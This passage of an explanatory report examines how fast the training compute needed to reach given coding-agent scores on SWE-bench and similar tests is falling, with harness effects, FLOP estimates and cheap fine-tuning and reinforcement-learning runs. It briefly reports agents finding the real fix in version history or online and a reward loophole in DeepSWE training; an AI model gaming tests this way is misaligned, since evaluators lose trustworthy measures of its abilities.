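# How fast the training compute needed for a given coding-agent score is falling

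## What a coding-agent score and a training-compute figure measure

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, edit and run code without a person directing each step. Researchers compare coding agents by their scores on fixed sets of programming tasks. They also compare the underlying models by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Both numbers are relevant to a proposed AI regulation called a compute cap, which would forbid training runs above a stated size, such as 10^25 FLOP.

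A legal cap on the size of training runs relies on dangerous abilities needing large runs. At any one moment they roughly do, since new abilities tend to appear first in frontier models, the most capable of their day, which take enormous runs. But the run needed for a given ability shrinks as methods and data improve, so a run under the cap can eventually produce the ability that the law was meant to prevent. The time until that happens is the cap's protective period. If the first model with the ability took 100 times the cap, and the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the protective period is two years. The calculation is easy, but it depends on two inputs that cause difficulty, a test score that stands in for the ability and a compute figure for each model that reaches the score.

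### One task, from bug report to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known set of coding tasks. It draws on the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A user who finds a bug there writes an "issue", and a developer who fixes it submits a "pull request", a bundle of changes that often includes new tests. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests and made tasks from the 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that turned at least one failing test into a passing one.

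One of them, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from code. A user had reported that an extension laid out the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a setting was on. The model receives this report and the whole repository from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. It does not see the developers' fix or the tests.

Repositories in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' fixes average 33 lines, so a good part of the work is finding the right place to edit. Much like a programmer, an agent searches for words from the bug report, opens likely files, reproduces the bug, edits the code, runs it and tries again. In the 2023 experiment, Jimenez and colleagues instead gave the relevant files to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the purpose, and asked for a patch in a single attempt. SWE-Llama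 edited the correct function but wrote it as if the setting were always on, whereas the developers' fix checks the setting first.

An automatic grader applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests: those that failed on the old code and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. In the Sphinx case, the mistake made the patch fail a test that builds the documentation with the setting off. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

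An agent's score depends only on the tests, so faulty tests can make it wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the scikit-learn library based on a report that a function ignores one of its options. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers settled in a discussion that the agent cannot read, so a correct fix would almost certainly fail. Patches can also pass the tests without being good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed patches by AI models and would have rejected many that had passed every test. A score of 70 percent therefore means that the agent's patches passed the tests on 70 percent of the tasks, and the share that a maintainer would accept is lower.

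### The later test sets

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench for vague issues and unfair tests. Three people reviewed each task. Most of the 500 would take an engineer less than an hour, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026, as its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

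In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 harder tasks from 41 repositories. The reference fixes average 107 lines across four files and can take a professional hours or days. To keep the answers out of training data, they took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences deter commercial reuse, withheld 858 more, and bought private code from start-ups for the remaining 276.

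Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, including debugging, security repairs and assembling proteins for synthesis. Version 2.0, which Merrill and Shaw announced in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (2025), has 89 tasks. Each task has a written instruction, a sealed-off computing environment and a test script, and the agent passes only if every test succeeds.

### Why the score belongs to a model and its harness together

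A language model cannot open a file on its own, so it runs inside a harness, which is software that supplies its tools and opening instructions and limits its time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In the current set-up described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the model takes one action at a time, and after each one it receives the result and a reminder of its remaining budget. It has a command line and two editing tools. For each task, it may use 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text it has already processed.

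Epoch AI adopted this set-up on 12 February 2026, when it overhauled its harness and test environments, raised the token limits and reran key models. Scores rose significantly, even though the models and tasks were the same. Because Epoch AI made the three changes together, nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed. Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out all results from before the overhaul.

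Older harnesses differed even more. OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7 to 28.3 percent on an easier 300-task version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. The gaps have since narrowed but not disappeared. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) covers 88 entries. Nearly all use mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and a few use commercial products. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, another plain command-line harness, with Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

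| Model | Test set | Score in a plain harness | Score in a commercial harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex), 76.2% (Factory) | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% (Codex) | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% (Codex) | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4-nano | SWE-bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% (Codex) | CAIS |

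The commercial harness raised scores in the CAIS runs and lowered them in the Vals AI runs, so no simple correction will put scores from commercial and minimal harnesses on one scale. Effort may explain part of the Vals AI result, because both models worked about four times as long on each task in the minimal harness as in Codex or Claude Code, at two to three times the cost.

The GPT-5.4 rows matter most for judging when small models catch up with large ones. Using Codex instead of Terminus-2 added 4 points to the full model's score and almost 15 to that of nano, the smallest model in the family. Nano trails the full model by between 3 and 13 points when both use the same harness, but it appears to be ahead if its Codex score is compared with the full model's Terminus-2 score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness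 moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15 percent. Weaker models are generally more sensitive to the choice of harness.

Smaller disturbances add up too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited memory and processing power than under strict limits. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Changes to the tasks also affect scores. When Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 percent. A model may also change while keeping the same name. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives 12.4 percent for GPT-5-nano in its own harness in December 2025, against 7.9 percent on the official leaderboard from October. The harness does not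 seem to explain the difference, because a new run in the official harness, also in December, scored 13.5 percent. The maintainers suspect that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime.

Some harnesses also let agents find the answers. CAIS found agents looking up the real fix in the project's version history or downloading the repaired code from the internet, and it now blocks both. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off network access.

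All this limits what we can conclude when two models' scores match. A gap of 5 points probably reflects a real difference between models if both were run in the same harness with the same settings, but it may not if the harnesses differed. For example, GPT 5.5 scores above 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and below 80 percent in Codex. This also affects regulation, because a better harness can raise an old model past a score it used to miss without a new training run, and a cap on training compute wouldn't prevent that.

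### Counting training compute

Developers of open models usually publish two facts from which anyone can estimate the training compute: the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens of training text. The estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters (those that the model uses for each token) and D the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, sets out the count behind the 6. When a model reads one token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, and that costs about twice as much, another 4.

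The rule ignores attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its input. Attention typically accounted for less than a tenth of total compute for the models in the GPT-3 paper. Its share grows with input length, so the rule underestimates compute by more when training includes very long documents or whole repositories.

Take a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 27 billion of them. On 15 trillion tokens of text its training compute is

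6 × (27 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

With 36 trillion tokens, the same model takes 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Nothing about the finished model's size gives the difference away.

A mixture-of-experts model is built differently. Its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and for each token a small routing component picks a few of them and leaves the rest idle. Such a model might have 30 billion parameters in total and use 3 billion at a time. The compute rule then takes the 3 billion, since idle parameters do no arithmetic; Epoch AI likewise counts only the active experts. On 15 trillion tokens:

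6 × (3 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Using the total of 30 billion parameters in the formula would give an answer ten times too high. Two models that a news report would both describe as having "tens of billions of parameters" can differ more than twentyfold in training compute (5.8 × 10^24 against 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP). A cap in FLOP could exclude the first model and still be far above the second model's compute. The claim that "a 30-billion-parameter model now matches last year's frontier" therefore gives very little information about compute unless the reader also knows the number of active parameters and training tokens.

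Companies with closed models seldom publish either number, so analysts estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. One of Epoch AI's worked examples involves 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed 30 percent of that speed, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If the true fraction were 45 percent, the total would be 50 percent higher. For many frontier models, the number of chips and the running time are guesses as well. The comparisons that matter most for a cap therefore tend to set a reliable figure for the smaller training run against a rough estimate for the larger one.

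Published figures of either kind usually cover pretraining only, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Better methods and data can let a developer reach an old score with less compute, or a higher score with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* pictures this as a line on a graph, with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical. An improvement shifts the line to the left. If it shifts by a factor of four, a score that used to need 4 × 10^24 FLOP now needs 10^24. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP now does what used to take 1.6 × 10^25, and researchers call that larger number the run's "effective compute".

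There is evidence that the new line does not run parallel to the old one. If it did, the two effects would always be the same size and the distinction would hardly matter. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These runs are tiny by present standards, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at a hundred million times more compute. Still, a saving measured on small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

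It also matters whether developers are catching up or advancing the frontier. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore treats the two kinds of progress separately. It defines catch-up progress by starting from a capability that someone has already reached with a known amount of compute and measuring how long it takes until a smaller amount is enough. Unlike the first developer, those who follow know that the capability is possible, can use some of the methods because they have leaked or been published, and can train on text that the stronger model wrote. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from. Frontier progress is also harder to observe, because it depends on what an old method would have achieved with an amount of compute that nobody tried.

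The rates in the following sections are catch-up rates, because the question about a compute cap starts from an ability that some large model already has. Each rate starts at the first crossing, the earliest release of any model that reaches a given score, and tracks the least compute known to reach that score from then on. If the first crossing took 10^25 FLOP and a model released 18 months later reached the same score with 10^24, the requirement fell tenfold in that time, or about 4.6-fold a year.

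The word "known" matters in that definition because the first developer to reach a score is seldom trying to minimize training compute, and a smaller run might have reached it on the same day had anyone tried. Part of a measured fall can therefore come from later developers cutting waste, which makes the fall look steeper than the improvement in methods behind it. The compute for the latest and smallest model on the list is also only the least that anyone has tried and published, so the true requirement may already be lower.

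## October 2023 to early 2025: frontier models set the first scores

The first coding-agent scores were close to zero. In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested several models on SWE-bench, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45. Claude 2 had no tools. A search program ranked the repository's files by the words they shared with the bug report, and the model read as many of the top files as fit into 13,000 tokens, then wrote a single patch.

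The search found at least one of the files that needed editing in only 35 percent of tasks. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens let in more files but lowered Claude 2's score to 1.22 percent. Giving the model exactly the right files raised its score to 4.8 percent, and cutting those files down to the lines around the fix raised it to 5.9 percent. A perfect search would therefore have tripled Claude 2's score, but the model would still have failed 94 percent of the tasks.

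*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let the model work step by step instead, which raised the scores of two models without retraining them. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023, went from 1.31 percent with the search-and-patch method to 12.47 percent in the new harness. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, went from 3.79 to 10.46 percent.

Further runs on an easier 300-task subset show where the gain came from. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7 percent of these tasks with search-and-patch, 11 percent with a plain command line and 18 percent with SWE-agent, so a little over half of the improvement came from letting the model run commands and see the results. The rest came from tools that suited the model, such as a viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejects edits with syntax errors. When the viewer showed whole files, the score dropped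 to 12.7 percent. The score was 15.7 percent with no search tool, but only 12 percent with one that stepped through results one by one, as human code editors do. The model tended to inspect every match and could use up its budget.

GPT-4 Turbo now held the record, fixing one bug in eight. With the old search-and-patch method, the same weights had fixed one in 76, fewer than Claude 2, so the earlier score had understated what the model could do. The record had risen sixfold in seven months, with a model that came out about a month after the benchmark.

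### From 33 to 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024 the best agents solved 20 percent of SWE-bench. That month OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, and scores jumped again, this time because the tasks had changed. Using Agentless, a harness that takes a model through a fixed series of steps, GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original tasks and 33.2 percent of the Verified ones. OpenAI had removed 68 percent of the tasks its reviewers examined. The remaining tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing faulty tasks caused part of the jump. Scores on the two sets can't be compared directly, and most later comparisons use Verified.

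The next large increase came from an upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that kept the same name. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), published on 22 October, reports 33.4 percent for the June 2024 version and 49.0 percent for the upgraded one. The previous record was 45 percent. Anthropic used a simple harness that gave the model a short prompt, a command line and a file editor, and let it run until it stopped on its own or filled its 200,000-token context window. Many successful runs took hundreds of turns.

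Anthropic also ran some older models in this harness, which makes their scores more comparable than most. Claude 3 Opus solved 22 percent of the tasks, according to *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, Keenable's compilation of Anthropic's published results. Because the harness was the same, the rise from 22 to 33 to 49 percent must come from the models, although Anthropic had tuned the harness for the newest one, which may have widened the gap somewhat.

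It is much less clear that larger training runs caused the climb. The upgraded Sonnet had the same price and speed as the June version, which suggests a model of similar size. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that Anthropic announced the same day, scored 40.6 percent, well above the June Sonnet. Haiku probably took less compute to train than the June Sonnet, which would make it an early case of catch-up, but there is no good public figure for its training compute.

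Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes a model that can answer immediately or reason at length first, and that was trained with somewhat less emphasis on competition problems and more on practical work. Sources give three different scores for the model. Anthropic reports 62.3 percent in a post about a tool that gives the model a place to think, Keenable's compilation lists 63.7 percent, and Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertises 70.3 percent.

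The two lower figures seem to be the same result. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks. Both 63.7 percent of 489 and 62.3 percent of 500 come to about 312 solved tasks, so the figures differ only in whether the 11 missing tasks count as failures. The trade magazine R&D World reported at the time that the 70.3 percent came from a custom harness. If that figure also refers to the 489 tasks, it is 344 solved tasks, or 68.8 percent of the full set. Whether a model had passed 70 percent by February 2025 therefore depends on the harness and possibly on how the 11 missing tasks are counted.

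Three months later, two models clearly passed 70 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), dated 22 May, reports 72.5 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 72.7 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of one task. Both ran on all 500 tasks with only a command line and a file editor, and without extended reasoning. Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* names OpenAI's codex-1 as a competitor that the new models outscored. Even if codex-1 had passed 70 percent slightly earlier, it would be a poor reference point because Epoch AI has no estimate of its training compute.

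### What better harnesses added

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, supply two of the comparisons below, all of which hold the model fixed.

| Model | Test set | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench | 1.3% (search-and-patch) | 12.5% (SWE-agent) | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | SWE-bench | 3.8% (search-and-patch) | 10.5% (SWE-agent) | Yang and colleagues |
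| GPT-4o | Verified | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3% (standard) | 70.3% (custom) | R&D World |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 72.7% (one attempt) | 80.2% (several attempts) | Anthropic |

Changing the harness multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by almost ten and raised Claude Sonnet 4's by about a tenth. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4 came from a procedure that used more compute, in which the model made several attempts at each task, a filter discarded patches that broke visible tests, and a scoring model picked the best of the rest. Most of the rise in the record score in the first year can be attributed to harnesses and the switch to Verified. From late 2024 onwards, the models account for more of it. By July 2025 the SWE-bench team had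 reported 65 percent on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code, so a good score no longer required elaborate tools.

DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the exception in the later rows. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools in their set-up, which ended the attempt.

Results from Anthropic's simple harness are safer starting points for calculating a catch-up rate than earlier results, because later developers have tested their models in similar harnesses.

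### Estimating a training run that nobody has disclosed

The most useful public compute figures for these closed models come from Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch marks each figure as high-precision, low-precision or speculative.

Epoch AI estimates from hardware that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, using a chip count and running time from second-hand reports. The list marks this figure low-precision, but Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning one with a 90 percent interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. The factor is 3 for "confident" estimates and 10 for "likely" ones. Taken literally, the "speculative" label means GPT-4 could have needed anything from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

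When it has even less information about a model, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known and, for each of several general benchmarks, such as exam questions, fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. It then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. This method produced the figures for GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10^25), GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25), Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25).

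Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute by leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate was about a third too low for Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta, and 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2.

The DeepSeek-V2 error shows a problem for any study of falling compute. The curves estimate how much compute a model would need if it were about as efficient as the models in the fit, most of which are from the Llama 3 period. A developer with better methods needs less compute than the estimate, so later models that match its model appear to have reduced compute by more than they did. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.2 times less than the estimate. A later model that matched it with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP would have cut the requirement by a factor of 4.5, but the published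 figure implies a factor of ten. Epoch AI advises against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores relate to compute.

There is little other evidence on training compute for 2024, but reported training costs give some independent support to the estimates for the Sonnet models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic gave the same cost for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and said it would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

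A training budget divided by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest is the usual hardware estimate. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At $4 an hour, $40 million buys 10 million chip-hours, and at 30 percent of top speed these yield

10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A budget of $80 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 50 percent of top speed, gives an estimate of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP if training used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Both budgets fit the phrase "tens of millions". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI gives a similar range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central figure of 3.4 × 10^25, roughly the geometric middle. These estimates do not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took slightly less compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

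A model's price and speed are weaker evidence of its training compute. Models with more active parameters cost more to run, so a constant price suggests a constant size. Anthropic kept Sonnet's price the same from June 2024 to May 2025, while its score on Verified rose from 33 to 73 percent. But prices also depend on profit margins and chips, and they don't show how many tokens a model was trained on.

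Epoch AI could estimate the training compute of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 only by comparing them with similar models, and it labels both estimates speculative. It suggests that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up Sonnet 3.5, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For Opus 4, it gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a best guess of 1.5 × 10^26, partly because Opus 4 could be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. But its estimates for those two models differ sevenfold, and the one for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the Opus 4 range.

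After that, there is very little data on training compute. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but gives no specific figure for any of them. Models that reason at length, such as o1 and o3, also use compute while answering, so a high score no longer indicates a particular amount of training compute. For most closed models since mid-2025, no usable estimate exists. There is therefore no good starting figure for calculating a catch-up rate for scores above the low seventies.

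### The reference marks

The 49 and 62 percent data points are the most reliable, because developers' statements about cost support the compute estimates and both scores come from a simple harness. The 72 percent score is equally reliable, but its compute estimate is much weaker. Starting from Opus 4 instead of Sonnet 4 would make any later compute saving look three times larger. Sonnet 4 is the better starting point because a catch-up rate is based on the least compute known to reach a score.

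The dates below are those of the model's release. Some scores came months later, when a suitable harness or test set existed.

| Score level | First model with a documented score | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (SWE-bench) | Claude 2, search-and-patch | July 2023 | No figure on Epoch AI's list | None |
| 12% (SWE-bench) | GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
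| 33% (Verified) | GPT-4o, Agentless | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| 49% (Verified) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Anthropic's simple harness | October 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| 62% (Verified) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple harness with a thinking tool | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 (1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | Low-precision |
| 72% (Verified) | Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's simple harness | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
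| 72% (Verified) | Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's simple harness | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Speculative |

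## Late 2024 to the end of 2025: small open models reach the 2024 scores

When Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified in October 2024, small open models could barely work as agents. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's programming model with 32 billion parameters, solved 7 percent of the tasks using OpenHands, an open-source harness with a command line and a file editor. It got stuck repeating the same action in 29 percent of its attempts. By August 2025, several open models of that size or smaller had scored above 49 percent.

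Much of the early improvement came from training after pretraining, at very little extra cost. Alibaba reports about 18 trillion tokens of general text for the Qwen2.5 models and another 5.5 trillion, mostly code, for the coding version. The compute rule then gives

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (23.5 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The university groups that turned it into a coding agent added a tiny fraction of that.

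### Making tasks to train on

An agent learns by working on bugs, so training one takes thousands of them, each with a running copy of the program and tests that check whether a fix works. Pan, Wang and colleagues built such a set from real pull requests in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). They chose 11 Python projects that SWE-bench does not use and installed the software that each old version needed. They kept a task only if the developers' fix made more tests pass. This produced 2,438 tasks and took about 200 hours of human work, or five minutes per task.

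*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order by getting the current version of each project running once and then breaking it in many ways. An agent installs the project and runs its tests, and a person spends about seven minutes checking the installation. A language model then rewrites functions badly or undoes an old pull request, while a simple program makes mechanical changes, such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator. Some tasks combine several bugs. The pipeline keeps the bugs that make at least one passing test fail, about half of them, and a language model writes a bug report for each task. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time.

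It is unclear whether training on planted bugs works as well as training on real ones. A model trained on 500 sessions from SWE-smith tasks scored 28 percent, about 8 points more than Pan and colleagues' model, but the two groups used different harnesses. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, even though SWE-smith has many more tasks. The same paper reports that training on a large collection of real tasks raised the score of another Alibaba model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, from 22 to 64 percent.

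### Learning from recorded sessions

The next step is to let a strong model attempt the tasks, record everything it does, and keep the sessions that end with passing tests. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most attempts failed (on the full task set, GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than 8 percent), but the group collected 491 successful sessions averaging about 19,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these sessions, continuing its training so that it learned to predict the stronger model's next action. Its score in OpenHands rose from 7.0 to 20.6 percent.

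The training went through the sessions at most five times, so the compute was no more than

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (491 × 19,000 × 5) = 9 × 10^18 FLOP.

That is about two millionths of the pretraining compute. A single H100 chip running at 30 percent of its top speed would need a little over eight hours for it.

Yang and colleagues used the same base model and about ten times as many sessions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 SWE-smith tasks and succeeded in 36 percent of them. Training on many solutions to the same easy task made the model worse, so the group kept at most three sessions per task, which left 5,016. Fine-tuning on those sessions raised the model's score from 6.8 to 40.2 percent, with one attempt per task in the SWE-agent harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2 percent in the same harness.

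Even if each session had 100,000 tokens and the training used each one five times, this fine-tuning would have taken 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of pretraining. Recording the sessions probably cost more than the fine-tuning. Each of the teacher's attempts had a $2 spending limit, so the total could have reached $36,000. These figures exclude the teacher's own training, which could arguably be counted too.

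The student copied the teacher's methods better than its ability to keep making progress. More than a quarter of the student's sessions contained a run of at least ten repetitive actions, compared with fewer than 4 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In over half of its failures, the student hit a limit on steps or cost, often before changing any source code.

Pan and colleagues also tried to rely less on a teacher model by adding 868 of the fine-tuned model's own successful sessions to the training data, but its score on an easier 300-task set fell from 15.3 to 8.7 percent. To learn from its own sessions, the model needed a training method that also used the failed ones.

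### Six days of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and receives a reward when the tests pass. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), published on 2 July, describes one such project in unusual detail. The cloud company Together AI and a group called Agentica trained their agent, DeepSWE-Preview, from Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3-32B. They used no recorded sessions from a stronger model.

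The team took 4,500 tasks from the *R2E-Gym* (2025) training environments, leaving out projects that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. In each round of training, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 sessions ran in parallel, each in an isolated copy of a project. The model could run commands, search, edit files and submit its work. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the patch passed every selected test within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

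The training method compares the eight attempts at each task. It makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. If all eight fail, the comparison can't improve the model. This probably explains why the team saw little improvement when it tried SWE-smith and SWE-Gym tasks, where the model often failed every attempt.

The team also ignored any session that ran out of time, steps or context. Otherwise, a model could fix the bug early, keep looking through other files without submitting, and still receive the reward. According to Together AI, rewarding such sessions reinforces bad habits until training collapses. With the filter, the model thought less at each step and took more steps. It also began to test unusual inputs and run the project's existing tests before submitting, without having been shown examples of this.

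After 200 rounds, or about 100,000 sessions, the score had risen from 23 to 42 percent. The final figure is 42.2 percent, averaged over 16 runs with one attempt per task. Training took six days on 64 H100 chips, which is 9,216 chip-hours, or $18,000 to $37,000 at $2 to $4 an hour. Even at top speed, the chips could have performed only

9,216 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second = 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

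Alibaba reports pretraining Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. The six days of training that nearly doubled the model's score therefore used at most half a percent as much compute as pretraining.

The 9,216 hours cover only the final run. The team also tried fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on sessions from Claude models before starting reinforcement learning, but the score had not improved after 100 rounds. The chip-hour count also leaves out the separate cluster that ran the tests, which could grow beyond 1,000 CPU cores.

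### One attempt or the best of many

Together AI advertised a score of 59 percent for DeepSWE-Preview, which scores 42 percent with a single attempt per task. For the higher score, the agent attempts each task 16 times and software picks one patch to submit. One model judges which attempts look successful, and another writes new tests to run on the patches. Neither model has access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so a user could do the same, but it would take more than 16 times the compute of a single attempt.

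Developers also report how often at least one of several attempts passes the hidden tests. This rate is the most that any method of choosing among those attempts could achieve, but a user with a new bug has no hidden tests to check them against.

| Agent | One attempt | Selected from several | At least one attempt passes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym 32B | 20.6% | 32.0% (16 attempts) | 42.8% (16 attempts) | Pan and colleagues |
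| R2E-Gym 32B | 34.4% | 51% (26 attempts) | No figure | Yang and colleagues |
| Skywork-SWE 32B | 38.0% | 47.0% (8 attempts) | No figure | Together AI |
| DeepSWE-Preview 32B | 42.2% | 59.0% (16 attempts) | 71.0% (16 attempts) | Together AI |

In April 2025, R2E-Gym scored 51 percent with 26 attempts per task, above the 49 percent that Anthropic's model had reached without so many attempts. With one attempt per task, R2E-Gym solved only about a third of the tasks. Large models such as Claude Sonnet 4 also score higher with repeated attempts, so a fair comparison uses single attempts for both models.

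### Summer 2025: small models pass 49 percent

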